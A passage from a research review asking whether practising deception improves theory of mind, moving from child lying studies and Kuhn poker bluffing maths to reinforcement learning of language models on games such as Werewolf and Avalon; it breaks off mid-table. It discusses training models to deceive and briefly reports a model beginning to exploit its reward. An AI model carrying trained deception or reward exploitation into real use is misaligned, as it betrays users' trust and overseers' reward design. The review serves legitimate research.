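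Better self-control could also explain part of the gain. To lie about the treat, a child has to hold back the true answer. Answering a false-belief question requires similar restraint, because the child knows where the marble is and has to name somewhere else. If the lessons had mainly strengthened self-control, children would be expected to improve on both kinds of test, although deception could also have strengthened the two abilities separately.

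It is also unclear how long the gain lasted. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, note that Ding's team gave the final tests the day after training ended. They suggest that the improvement may have been a short-term effect of repeated practice in taking another person's perspective.

If they are right, practice without deception might have worked as well. In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, researchers gave children two weeks of tasks about mental states, with feedback. The children improved on false-belief tests compared with a control group taught number conservation, the principle that rearranging objects does not change how many there are. In a second study, training about desire and perception also improved theory of mind. Ding's team compared lessons in deception with no lessons,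 so their experiment cannot show whether deception added anything to ordinary teaching about other people's perspectives.

### Teaching about minds makes children lie

Three years earlier, some of the same researchers had tested the reverse effect. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding, Lee, Henry Wellman and colleagues studied three-year-olds who kept telling the truth in a hiding game even though they lost the treat every time. The researchers taught some of the children about mental states and others about physical concepts.

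South Carolina Public Radio (2015) reported that when the children played again two weeks later, those who had learned about mental states lied in about six of ten rounds, and the others in fewer than two. The effect lasted more than a month. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers argue that the children had not just memorised their lessons, because they applied them to a new problem and still did so weeks later. This is better evidence of lasting transfer than the four-day study provides.

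Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, studied the question in this same direction, but with older children and prosocial lies. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a piece of crumpled paper, and the research assistant who had supposedly chosen it asked whether the children liked it. All 66 children in the final sample had answered honestly before training.

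Half the children then spent four weekly sessions on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes. A student teacher asked what each character thought, what one character believed about another's thoughts, and how someone could change a character's mind. The control group discussed stories about physical events. The table gives each group's average scores.

| Measure | Group | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
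|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of minds (0–8) | Trained | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| | Control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying (0–2) | Trained | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| | Control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The training had a large effect on both measures, but six months later the two groups were about the same again. Understanding rose partly because the children had practiced on similar material, since the tests used the same four kinds of story as the lessons. The effect on polite lying is better evidence of transfer, because the lessons deliberately left out stories about white lies. But the children's gains in understanding explained only about 6% of the variation in their later lying. The trained group also wrote stories and did exercises on verbs such as "think", while the control group did neither.

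Gao and colleagues' data therefore support the 2015 result, at least for a few weeks, but do not test the four-day result. They also show that a test on the day after training can miss a lot.

If causation runs in both directions, understanding what others believe helps a child mislead them, and misleading them gives the child practice in thinking about beliefs. This supports a modest version of the claim, but it does not make deception the best place to start, because lessons about beliefs strengthen the same understanding directly. Two reviews cited by Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation between lying and theory of mind is small.

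In the 2015 study, researchers taught children about minds, and the children began to lie when a game rewarded it. Training a language model on beliefs, with no deception in the training material, might therefore also make it better at lying.

### Children who work it out for themselves

Most children learn to lie without lessons. Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018), in *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, followed children with an average age of just under three through ten sessions. The children learned at different rates, which TIME's *Lessons Learned From Seeing Kids Learn to Lie* (2017) reports were related to cognitive skills. Those with better theory of mind and executive function learned faster. This fits the 2015 result, in which understanding comes first and makes deception easier to learn.

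Longer studies can also check the order in which lying and theory of mind develop. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Each time, the children could win up to ten stickers by lying about where they had hidden them. Lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. Children who lied more at the second test did worse at the third on questions about how a mistaken person would feel. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more honest children may have been more sensitive to the experimenter's feelings.

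The averages from this study show how little false-belief understanding the game requires:

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Children passing the false-belief task | 10% | 30% | 51% |

At the first test, 10% of children passed the false-belief task. Even if they had lied in every round, they would have contributed at most 1.0 of the average 4.6 lies, so at least three-quarters of the lies came from children who had failed it. The scores were spread so widely that most children must have lied either nearly always or hardly ever, so they were not just pointing at random. Some who failed the task may have understood false beliefs but been confused by the wording of a single test question. Even so, a child can apparently become a consistent liar in this game by understanding something simpler, such as that the other player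 wants the sticker. In Zhao and colleagues' data, understanding that people want different things predicted later lying, but understanding false beliefs did not.

Wang and colleagues repeated the study with 104 slightly older children, asking them harder questions and having them explain their answers. This time, earlier false-belief understanding did predict later lying, even after the researchers controlled for age, verbal ability, self-control and family background. Earlier lying again did not predict later false-belief understanding.

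Neither study included any teaching, so both could miss an effect that appears only with intensive practice. But they suggest that ordinary lying adds little to a child's understanding of false beliefs over a few months, and that the four-day result is more likely an effect of the lessons than of lying itself.

### Seeing through other people's tricks

If practice in deception teaches children how a misled person thinks, it should help them notice when someone is misleading them. *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022) tested this with 80 three-year-olds in Singapore, who were randomly assigned to training in deception or training about conservation. "Epistemic vigilance" means being careful about what one accepts from others. The children trained in deception became better at resisting misleading information about the names of objects, but they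 did no better than the controls when the task involved pointing to where an object was.

Learning to deceive did help the children avoid being deceived, but the benefit was surprisingly uneven. Children usually deceive in hiding games by pointing to locations, so one might have expected the benefit to appear there first. The control lessons had nothing to do with other people, and lessons in perspective-taking might have had the same effect as the deception training.

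*Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Participants had to work out the structure of a rectangle using clues from fictional characters. Some characters were helpful, some chose clues at random, and some tried to mislead without saying anything false. Participants learned efficiently from the helpful characters. They could also tell when a character was being unhelpful, but they struggled to learn the strategy behind the misleading clues, even if they had practised giving misleading clues themselves.

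These participants had to infer how a particular deceiver chose what to reveal, so general suspicion was not enough. Their task was close to what a villager must do in the game Werewolf. The result shows that playing the deceiver does not automatically teach someone to reason about one, though the practice may have been too short, or the strategies too hard to infer in any case.

### Misleading objects and the language of belief

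Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of deceptive material from that of the language people use to talk about it. In a sentence such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", the clause "the marble is in the basket", which linguists call a sentential complement, can be false while the whole sentence is true. Some psychologists think that mastering this construction gives children a way to represent false beliefs.

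Hale and Tager-Flusberg tested the idea in 2003 with children aged three to five. According to *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* (Durrleman, Bentea and colleagues, 2022), the training used sentences of the form "Sally says that ...", about characters who reported events wrongly. The children's scores on several theory-of-mind tests rose. Training on relative clauses, which are about equally complex, did not raise them, so the gain did not come from grammar practice in general. But because the characters' reports were false, the experiment could not show whether the children had learned from the sentences or from the examples of people being wrong.

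Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, separated the two. They gave three-year-olds three training sessions, some of which used misleading objects, such as a sponge that looks like a rock. The results were as follows:

| Training | Misleading objects | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the objects | Yes | Only remarks such as "Oh! Look!" | No improvement |
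| Talking about the objects | Yes | Shifts of perspective, without words such as "think" | Improvement |
| Practising sentential complements | No | Complement sentences | Improvement |
| Both | Yes | Complement sentences about the objects | Largest improvement |

Language training helped the children even without misleading objects, but the objects did not help without conversation. Combining the two worked better than language training alone, perhaps because a sponge that looks like a rock makes it easy to see the difference between what someone thinks and what is true. Conversation also helped when it included no mental-state words, so the useful part may have been hearing about one object from two points of view.

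A child who picks up the sponge is fooled by it, but isn't asked to mislead anyone else or rewarded for doing so. The lack of improvement from misleading objects alone is therefore not evidence against deception training. But it does suggest another explanation for the gain in the four-day study. The adults who taught children to mislead their opponent may also have explained why the trick works. If so, talking about what another person would wrongly think could have produced the gain.

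Language training may raise children's test scores by helping them understand the questions rather than by improving their theory of mind, since a question like "Where does Sally think the marble is?" uses much the same grammar as the lessons. For this reason, Durrleman and colleagues included tests with very little language when they tried such training with autistic children.

### Misleading a partner for their own good

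Many arguments for deception training assume that people use theory of mind best when they compete. In *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) compared competition with cooperation while keeping the deception the same. In the competitive version of their game, a four-year-old hid a sticker under one of two cups and kept it if the experimenter guessed wrong. In the cooperative version, the child hid two stickers under one cup, and the child and the experimenter each got one if the experimenter guessed wrong. The experimenter always chose the cup that the child pointed to, so in both versions the child had to point to the empty cup to get a sticker.

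The younger four-year-olds among the 120 children won more stickers when cooperating than when deceiving. The older ones did equally well at both. A separate test of self-control, in which children had to say "day" for a picture of night and "night" for a picture of day, showed no such advantage for cooperation. Adults who played an online version also did better when cooperating, even after the researchers allowed for how they felt about deceiving someone.

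The effect on the children was small. Even with age and gender included, the researchers' statistical model explained less than 6% of the variation in how many stickers children won. The advantage was missing in the first round, when 61% of all the children succeeded, not far above the 50% that random pointing would produce. It appeared from the second round, after the children had seen how the experimenter responded. Since pointing to the empty cup always works in this game, the children may have differed in how readily they applied a simple rule rather than in how well they understood the experimenter's beliefs.

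Children's willingness to deceive may also matter. In *The Permission Paradox* (2026), researchers told some of 279 children aged three to six that they were allowed to deceive in a game. They expected this to increase deception, but it made the children deceive less, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*. A child who tells the truth in such a game may therefore be able to lie but unwilling to. This is a bigger problem for the 2015 study, which measured success by whether children lied, than for the four-day study. The four-day study measured theory of mind, and greater willingness to lie would not by itself help a child work out where Sally will look.

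Tsoi and colleagues did not train anyone, so they cannot show that cooperative practice teaches more than competitive practice. But their results count against the idea that people think hard about another mind only when they face an opponent.

### From children to language models

The four-day study does show that a learner can practise deception and then do better on tests that involve no deception. That makes the same result in a language model more plausible. How much more plausible depends on whether the children improved for reasons that would also apply to a model.

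Three-year-olds usually fail false-belief tests, while recent reasoning models pass the simple ones. A few days of practice at deceiving may give a child an ability that was about to develop anyway. A model that already answers correctly can't improve on the same questions, so researchers would have to look for gains on harder questions or in how the model applies its answers when it acts.

Language models also start with far more text about what people think, say and wrongly believe than any child hears. If conversation produced most of the gain in the four-day study, deception training would give a model more of what it already has in abundance. But a lot of exposure does not guarantee that a learner uses it well. The children in Lohmann and Tomasello's study had been hearing people talk for three years, and three focused sessions still helped them. Even so, text that explains beliefs clearly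 would be a more obvious remedy for a model than lying. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' work on the word "thinks" shows that familiar language can also mislead a model.

Young children and language models also tend to make different mistakes. Young children tend to say that Sally will look where the marble really is. Practice in pointing away from the real location works against this mistake, whether or not it improves their understanding. Some reasoning models, such as o1-preview, tend to make the opposite mistake and name the old location too often, so similar practice could make their answers worse.

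It is also unclear whether self-control has a counterpart in a language model. A three-year-old may know that lying would win the treat and still blurt out the truth. A model trained to be honest may similarly resist an instruction to deceive, and further training could make it comply without improving its ability to reason about beliefs. The fading that Gao and colleagues found may also matter less for models, because their parameters do not change between training runs, although later training could still undo a gain.

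The biggest difference may be how the learner gets the idea to deceive. Ding's team taught the children in the experimental group to deceive, while the control children played the same game for four days without that help and did not improve. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is more like the control condition, because the model plays, wins or loses, and receives no explanation. With enough rounds it will probably discover deception anyway, as children do. But the children who improved in the four-day study had been shown what to do, and the longer studies found no sign that children who learned to lie without lessons became better at understanding false beliefs. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that explain why a lie would work more closely resembles the lessons that helped.

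## Bluffing in poker and other simple games

In the smallest versions of poker, one can calculate exactly how often a player should bluff with a weak hand. The calculation shows how much a good bluffer needs to know about other players' minds.

### Three cards and one bet

Harold Kuhn published a simple poker game in 1950. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) used it to study how quickly a program can learn an opponent's weaknesses. The pack has only a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card, leaving the third unseen. The first player then either bets another chip or checks, which means passing. If the first player bets, the second can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second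 can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold.

Most decisions are obvious. The King always wins, so its holder should never fold, and the holder of the Jack should never call. The first player gains nothing by betting the Queen, since an opponent with the Jack will fold and one with the King will call. The first player should therefore bet only with the King or, as a bluff, with the Jack.

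The difficult decision comes when the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Folding loses the one chip already in the pot. Calling wins two chips if the bettor has the Jack and loses two if the bettor has the King. Suppose the first player bets the Jack with probability $b$ and the King with probability $k$. The two cards are equally likely to start with, so calling and folding are equally good when

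$$\frac{2b - 2k}{b + k} = -1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = 3b$$

The first player should therefore bet the Jack once for every three bets with the King. A quarter of the bets are then bluffs, so calling with the Queen earns $\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times 2 = -1$, the same as folding.

When one in four of the first player's bets is a bluff, the opponent can't gain by changing how often it calls. If the first player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling with the Queen. If the first player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold the Queen, and the first player wins fewer chips with the King.

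The second player needs a similar defence. Checking with the Jack always costs the first player one chip. Betting it loses two chips to the King, and against the Queen it loses two if the opponent calls and wins one if the opponent folds. If the Queen calls with probability $c$, betting the Jack is worth

$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\left[-2c + (1 - c)\right] = \frac{-1 - 3c}{2}$$

This equals −1 when $c$ is one third, so the second player should call with the Queen a third of the time. After a check, the second player should bet every King and a third of its Jacks, which again makes one bluff for every three strong bets. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because it acts first.

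### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

A player could follow the first player's strategy by rolling a six-sided die. They would always bet the King, bet the Jack on a one or a two, and, after checking with the Queen, call a bet on a four or lower. Working out these frequencies takes some thought about what an opponent could infer from a bet, but a player can use them without thinking about the opponent. A learner could also find them by trial and error.

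It isn't clear that such a bluff creates a false belief. An opponent who knows the strategy will correctly put the chance of a bluff at one in four. This estimate is misleading when the bettor has the Jack, but the opponent has not misunderstood anything. A model rewarded for successful bluffs is still practising deception in the ordinary sense, but an optimal bluffer needs only to bluff at the right frequencies.

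The same is true of full-sized games. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em that plays the same way against everyone. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a standard forced bet per hand against it, on average.

An equilibrium strategy does not take full advantage of bad players. In Kuhn's game, a first player who uses one loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, no matter how often the second player bluffs with the Jack or calls with the Queen. To do better, the first player has to find out the opponent's mistakes.

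Hoehn and colleagues built six flawed opponents to test this. One folded the Queen to 83% of bets and bluffed with the Jack only 20% of the time. The best reply to this opponent is to bet every Jack, check every King and fold the Queen to any bet. That wins about 0.05 chips per hand, whereas the equilibrium strategy loses about 0.06. But this reply is also predictable. An opponent who noticed it would start calling every bet with the Queen and bluffing with every Jack, and the first player would then lose half a chip per hand.

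One of the learning programs estimated how often the opponent made each of these two choices, then played the best reply. Another kept no model of the opponent and gradually favoured whichever of seven ready-made strategies had won the most. The program with the opponent model needed about 200 hands to come close to the best possible winnings against this opponent, while the other had not done so after 900. Modelling usually began to increase winnings much sooner, and switching from exploring to exploiting after about 50 hands worked well against all six opponents. The exception was a program that started with firm but mistaken expectations and was slow to correct them.

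Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) also report that a program that models its opponents had a significant advantage in a three-player version of the game, against opponents that included exact equilibrium strategies.

Modelling opponents helps when they have regular weaknesses and there is time to find them. But the successful model in the two-player game consists of only two numbers: how often the opponent calls with the Queen and how often it bluffs with the Jack. These numbers describe the opponent's habits, not its beliefs. A player might therefore do well at poker, and even adapt skilfully to each opponent, without attributing thoughts to any of them.

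### Simulated players that reason about each other

Beliefs matter more when the opponent is also watching and adapting. Suppose Ann has often played paper in rock-paper-scissors. A zero-order player notices patterns but does not think about other minds, so a zero-order Ben expects paper and plays scissors. A first-order Ann realises that Ben has noticed her habit, so she expects scissors and plays rock. A second-order Ben expects her to reason this way and play rock, so he plays paper.

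de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated players of this kind in four competitive games. Three were versions of rock, paper, scissors, two of them with five possible moves. The fourth was a bidding game in which each player has tokens numbered one to five and uses one per round. The higher token wins the round, so a player who uses the five early has to manage without it later.

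In all four games, players with first-order or second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents with less, but third-order theory of mind added little. As in poker, a player can avoid losing on average by choosing at random, so the benefit of theory of mind comes from playing against predictable opponents.

de Weerd and colleagues wanted to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that social understanding evolved because it helped individuals deceive and manipulate each other. Their results support part of it, since they show that reasoning about other minds can pay in competition. But the games do not require anyone to lie or to hide a role. The players have to outguess each other, which is enough to make theory of mind useful without any reward for causing false beliefs.

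Cooperation can also make higher-order theory of mind useful. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested the Vygotskian hypothesis that such abilities developed because of cooperation. In the game, two players each have a token in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and only the Sender knows where both tokens should end up. The Sender moves first, and the Receiver has to work out a destination from those moves because the players cannot communicate in any other way.

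A zero-order Sender tries a sequence of moves, sees where the Receiver goes, and expects the same response next time. If the Receiver goes to the wrong square, the Sender expects it to go there again, but the Receiver has learned that the moves do not mean that square and will try another. A first-order Receiver can also learn from a message it has never seen before. If the pair already had a working signal for the intended square, the Sender would have used it, so a new message probably means a square that has no such signal.

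First-order and second-order theory of mind could help the players set up a code more quickly, although the benefit depended on the player's role. In some cases, pairs cooperated better when they reasoned at a lower order. Once both players know the code, they can simply use it, so theory of mind may matter much less after they have worked out how to cooperate.

Trading combines the two motives, because both sides can gain from an exchange but each wants the better deal. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) simulated trading and found that first-order players made better trades. Second-order players did better still because they considered what competing traders might offer. The returns again diminished above second order.

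Theory of mind therefore helped in all three settings, and these results do not show that it helps most with deception. The simulations show when theory of mind is useful, but not whether or how a learner would acquire it through practice, because the programmers gave each player its order of theory of mind.

### Does deception start an arms race?

If a deceiver and its target each need to reason one order above the other, deception should push both towards ever higher orders of reasoning. Saad and colleagues attribute this argument to Stefan Sarkadi, and the simulated societies in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* are consistent with it. Alon and colleagues point out that a manipulator must also hide its intentions, so the target can look for those too.

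De Weerd and colleagues' results suggest that such a race soon slows down. An extra order of reasoning helps most against an opponent exactly one order below, and reasoning at too high an order can backfire. For example, if Ann keeps playing paper out of habit, a zero-order Ben plays scissors and wins, while a second-order Ben expects her to outthink him and switch to rock, so he plays paper and only draws. Saad and colleagues note that people seem to reason mostly at the first or second order.

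In a simple game like Kuhn poker, an arms race in theory of mind may end with both players randomizing their bluffs instead of modeling each other. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate leaves no pattern to exploit, whatever order of theory of mind the opponent uses.

Bluffing at a calculated frequency is much less practical in conversation. Nobody can calculate how often a werewolf should say "I am a villager", and what the werewolf should say next depends on what the others have just said. The argument for an arms race is therefore stronger for games with group discussion than for poker. Still, the simple games show that pressure to deceive well doesn't necessarily push a player to understand minds.

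### A secret word

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues made an early attempt to train a language model on a verbal game of this kind, called Adversarial Taboo. One player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it without realising. The second player wins by working out the word and naming it. The first player therefore has to conceal the target word, and the second has to infer the first player's hidden intention from what they say.

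This comes closer to deceiving a particular person than betting a Jack does, because a hint that is safe with one partner may be obvious to another. But Cheng and colleagues report the benefit as better reasoning, so the result does not show whether the model got better at tracking beliefs. A player could also succeed by steering towards topics in which the word is common, regardless of what the other player suspects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the method for using a single game and for training on games collected beforehand rather than updating the model as it plays.

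### Self-play with a language model

Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources they value differently. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 for the outcome of each game. Training took 400 updates, each based on 128 samples of play.

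Some seats are easier to win from than others, so the researchers kept a running average result for each seat in each game and subtracted it from the reward. A win from a favourable seat then counted for less than a win from a difficult one. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning. The text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

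The table shows the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests. Six cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science, and one covers many academic subjects.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.0 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe | 41.3 |
| Self-play, negotiation | 40.0 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 |
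| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating a stronger model's Kuhn poker games | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |

Training on three-card poker raised the average by 9.4 points, and training on tic-tac-toe raised it by 7.3, even though tic-tac-toe players see the whole board and have nothing to bluff about. Most of the improvement therefore did not require hidden information or deception. But tic-tac-toe does require players to anticipate an opponent's replies, so this comparison does not rule out a benefit from thinking about other players.

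The remaining two-point advantage for poker is hard to interpret. Nearly all of it comes from two small mathematics contests, and adding tic-tac-toe to poker cancelled it. It may still be real, since a later study with a different reward also found a small lead for poker. But the obvious explanation is that poker gives practice with probabilities, which helps in mathematics whether or not the model thinks about its opponent.

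### What carried over to mathematics

To find out why the games helped, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring kinds of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. These were the frequencies late in training:

| Kind of reasoning | In poker | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Going through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
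| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

In one poker example, the model holds the Jack and faces a bet. It folds because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. This is sound reasoning by cases, but it does not involve the opponent's beliefs. The model reasons the same way in mathematics when it tries the possible values of a number in turn. The similar percentages alone do not prove that this habit came from the game, because working through cases is normal in mathematics, but its use did increase during training.

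Pattern recognition is the category most likely to include reasoning about an opponent. In the researchers' example from the game, the model notes that the other player has won twice with the King and concludes that this player probably has strong cards or bluffs consistently. Their example from mathematics is that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. Because the category covers both kinds of reasoning, it cannot show that any understanding of opponents carried over.

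The poker example is not good opponent modelling either. Holding the Jack, the model writes that betting might exploit the opponent's "aggressive calling pattern", but an opponent who calls too often is the worst kind to bluff. By the calculation above, betting the Jack against someone who always calls loses two chips, while checking loses only one.

Self-play also gives a model little reason to learn about unfamiliar minds, because its opponent is always a copy of itself. The fixed Gemini opponent was more stable, and the model's win rate against it rose from 0% to 62.5%. Yet this training did not improve the average test score, which suggests that the model learned little beyond how to beat that opponent.

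### A new game about deception

The same researchers tested their models on games outside the training. One was Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. These are the win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.6 |
| Instruction-trained model | 75.5 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 79.9 |
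| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6 |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8 |
| Trained on all three | 84.0 |

The model trained on poker became much better at a game of deception, but the one trained on tic-tac-toe improved nearly as much, so practice at bluffing explains little of the gain. Much of it may come from learning to take part in a game at all. The starting model won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple game, while all the trained models won more than 97%. That gap is easier to explain if the starting model often failed to give a valid move. When the three models trained on a single game played Truth and Deception against each other, the poker model did worst, winning 45.4% of its games, while the negotiation model won 55.8%.

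None of these tests measures false-belief understanding. Poker training might make a model better at tracking what others know, but it might equally make it better at following instructions and working through problems step by step. These general skills could also raise its score on a false-belief test. For example, a model can more easily answer a question about what Ruth thinks Omar thinks if it goes through each person's knowledge in turn, which it can learn to do from mathematics or tic-tac-toe.

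### Rewarding better reasoning, and adding more games

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept the same three games but changed the reward. They worried that winning alone could reinforce rules of thumb that are useful only in the game. They therefore had GPT-4 judge how well the model reasoned, and changed the advantage to

$$A = A_{\text{game}} \times \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Here $A_{\text{game}}$ is the advantage from winning or losing, $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, and $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent during the game. A model that wins by following a rule specific to the game can therefore receive almost no credit for winning.

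The trained model did better than the starting model on every test reported, including mathematics and programming. Some of these tests are small. Its score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers out of 30. When Feng and colleagues reran Liu and colleagues' method, the resulting model scored 45% on another contest, below the starting model's 50%. Gains from game training can evidently vary with the setup.

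The way they judge reasoning matters more for theory of mind. In their example of reasoning that deserves a low $\varphi$, a player with the lowest card sees the opponent bet, takes this as a sign of strength and folds. Their example of good reasoning lists the cases and calculates expected values. This reward is sensible if the aim is better mathematics, but it would discourage working out what an opponent holds from how they bet, which is a basic form of social reading, unless the model expressed it in general terms. The score for $\psi$ partly compensates, since a quarter of it depends on adapting to the opponent or the state of the game.

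In Truth and Deception, the new method won 80% of its games and the old one won 72%. Each played about ten matches, so the difference is less than one match.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write 26 new games based on the original three. A second model independently programmed each game from its written rules to check that both versions behaved the same way. The researchers then trained models first to imitate a larger model's play and later by having them play against themselves.

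Across 13 tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after the first stage and 64.9% after the second. Unlike the earlier studies, this one also tested the same amount of imitation training on reasoning problems that were not games. The model scored 60.8% after that training, so the first stage of game training had an advantage of only 1.7 points. The advantage was about 3 points on two other models, but on a fourth, training on the non-game problems scored 5.8 points higher.

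The tests again covered general reasoning, though two look relevant to theory of mind. In Web of Lies, people make statements about whether others tell the truth. It is a logic puzzle that one can solve by marking each person "truthful" or "lying" in turn. Tracking Shuffled Objects asks who has which object after several swaps. This resembles the story of Sally's marble, except that no one has a mistaken belief. Li and colleagues found large gains in logical reasoning and tracking. Such gains could help a model with false-belief stories, but they should help just as much with the question about the marble in the photograph.

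Lyu and colleagues' results with Who's the Spy raised the same difficulty. General reasoning is therefore the first explanation to rule out when a model improves after practising deception.

Kuhn poker is unusually well suited to this. Researchers could train one copy of a model against an opponent that always folds the Queen to a bet, and another against one that always calls with it. Both copies would face the same cards, probabilities and hidden information. Bluffing with the Jack would cut the first copy's average loss from one chip to half a chip, but raise the second's from one chip to two. Only the first copy would be rewarded for misleading its opponent. If it then improved more than the second on false-belief questions, without a matching gain on the photograph questions, the difference would be hard to attribute to better general reasoning.

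## Reinforcement learning in Werewolf and Avalon

Werewolf and Avalon test the claim better than poker does, because players deceive by talking, and which deceptions work depends on what the other players suspect. In the most detailed study of training on these games, Zhang and colleagues ran separate experiments that rewarded models for winning, for inferring hidden roles and for steering votes, so the improvements from each reward can be compared.

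### The rules

In Werewolf, the werewolves know each other, and the villagers win if they vote out every werewolf. Many versions give some villagers special powers. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-player version with a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Seer learns whether one chosen player is a werewolf, and the Doctor can protect one player from being killed. The Seer's knowledge helps only if the other players believe it, and a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

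One Night Werewolf has a single night, followed by one discussion and one vote. It adds a Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wins with the werewolf's team.

In Avalon, no player is eliminated. Players propose a team for each mission, everyone votes on whether to approve it, and the team's members secretly choose whether to support or sabotage the mission. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. The good side needs three successful missions, but even then an evil player called the Assassin can win the game for evil by correctly naming Merlin. Merlin therefore tries to guide the other good players without seeming to know too much, while the Assassin tries to work out who has that knowledge.

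### Rewarding only wins

Zhang and colleagues trained small open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. They report results for three Qwen models, GLM-4-9B and DeepSeek-7B.

They began with an outcome reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model controlled one player, whose role and side changed from game to game, and untrained language models controlled the rest.

The results were noisy. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but its mean over the whole run was only 0.25, so the model must have spent most of its training close to where it started. In Werewolf, the reward peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. These values are close to 7/8 and 3/8, as they would be if each point on the curve were an average of eight games. In that case, a model with an even chance of winning each game would win at least seven out of eight by luck about once every 28 steps,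 so the peak would be very weak evidence that the model had improved.

Performance in One Night Werewolf was about the same at the end of training as at the start. The best result came from Secret Hitler, another hidden-role game, which ended at about 0.63. But its average over training was 0.61, so it may have been an easier game to win.

Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, which cannot separate good play from an opponent's blunders. Changing roles may have added to the noise, because a model can be rewarded for drawing a strong role, just as it could be for getting a favourable seat in Liu and colleagues' games.

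Outcome rewards can work better when combined with other training measures. In *One Model, All Roles*, a 4-billion-parameter model played every role in Werewolf, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The researchers first had the model imitate expert games, then used GPT-5 to withhold credit from badly written or unreasoned turns, and stopped training when the model began to exploit the reward. They report that training fails easily without these measures.

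They also found that werewolves who survived had hidden their identity well in 59% of cases, against 35% for those voted out earlier. This shows that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but not that training taught the model to conceal its identity, because the comparison doesn't measure the model before and after training.

These results weaken the argument for deception training, which assumes that rewarding a model for winning teaches it to track other players' beliefs. If wins depend mostly on other things, the reward will strengthen those instead.

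### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

The same models learned more reliably from a belief reward. At certain points in a game, the model wrote down what it thought about the other players' roles, and the program compared this with the truth:

$$R_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} m(b_k, z_k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of such points, $b_k$ is what the model wrote at point $k$, $z_k$ is the truth, and $m$ scores the match from 0 to 1. When the model names a set of suspects, $m$ is the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct names divided by the sum of the number of names given and the number of actual werewolves. If there are two werewolves and the model names three players, one of whom is a werewolf, it scores 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4.

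In the basic experiment the model read part of a game and had to identify each player's team in Avalon or the set of werewolves in Werewolf. The table gives approximate scores, in per cent, from early and late in training:

| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
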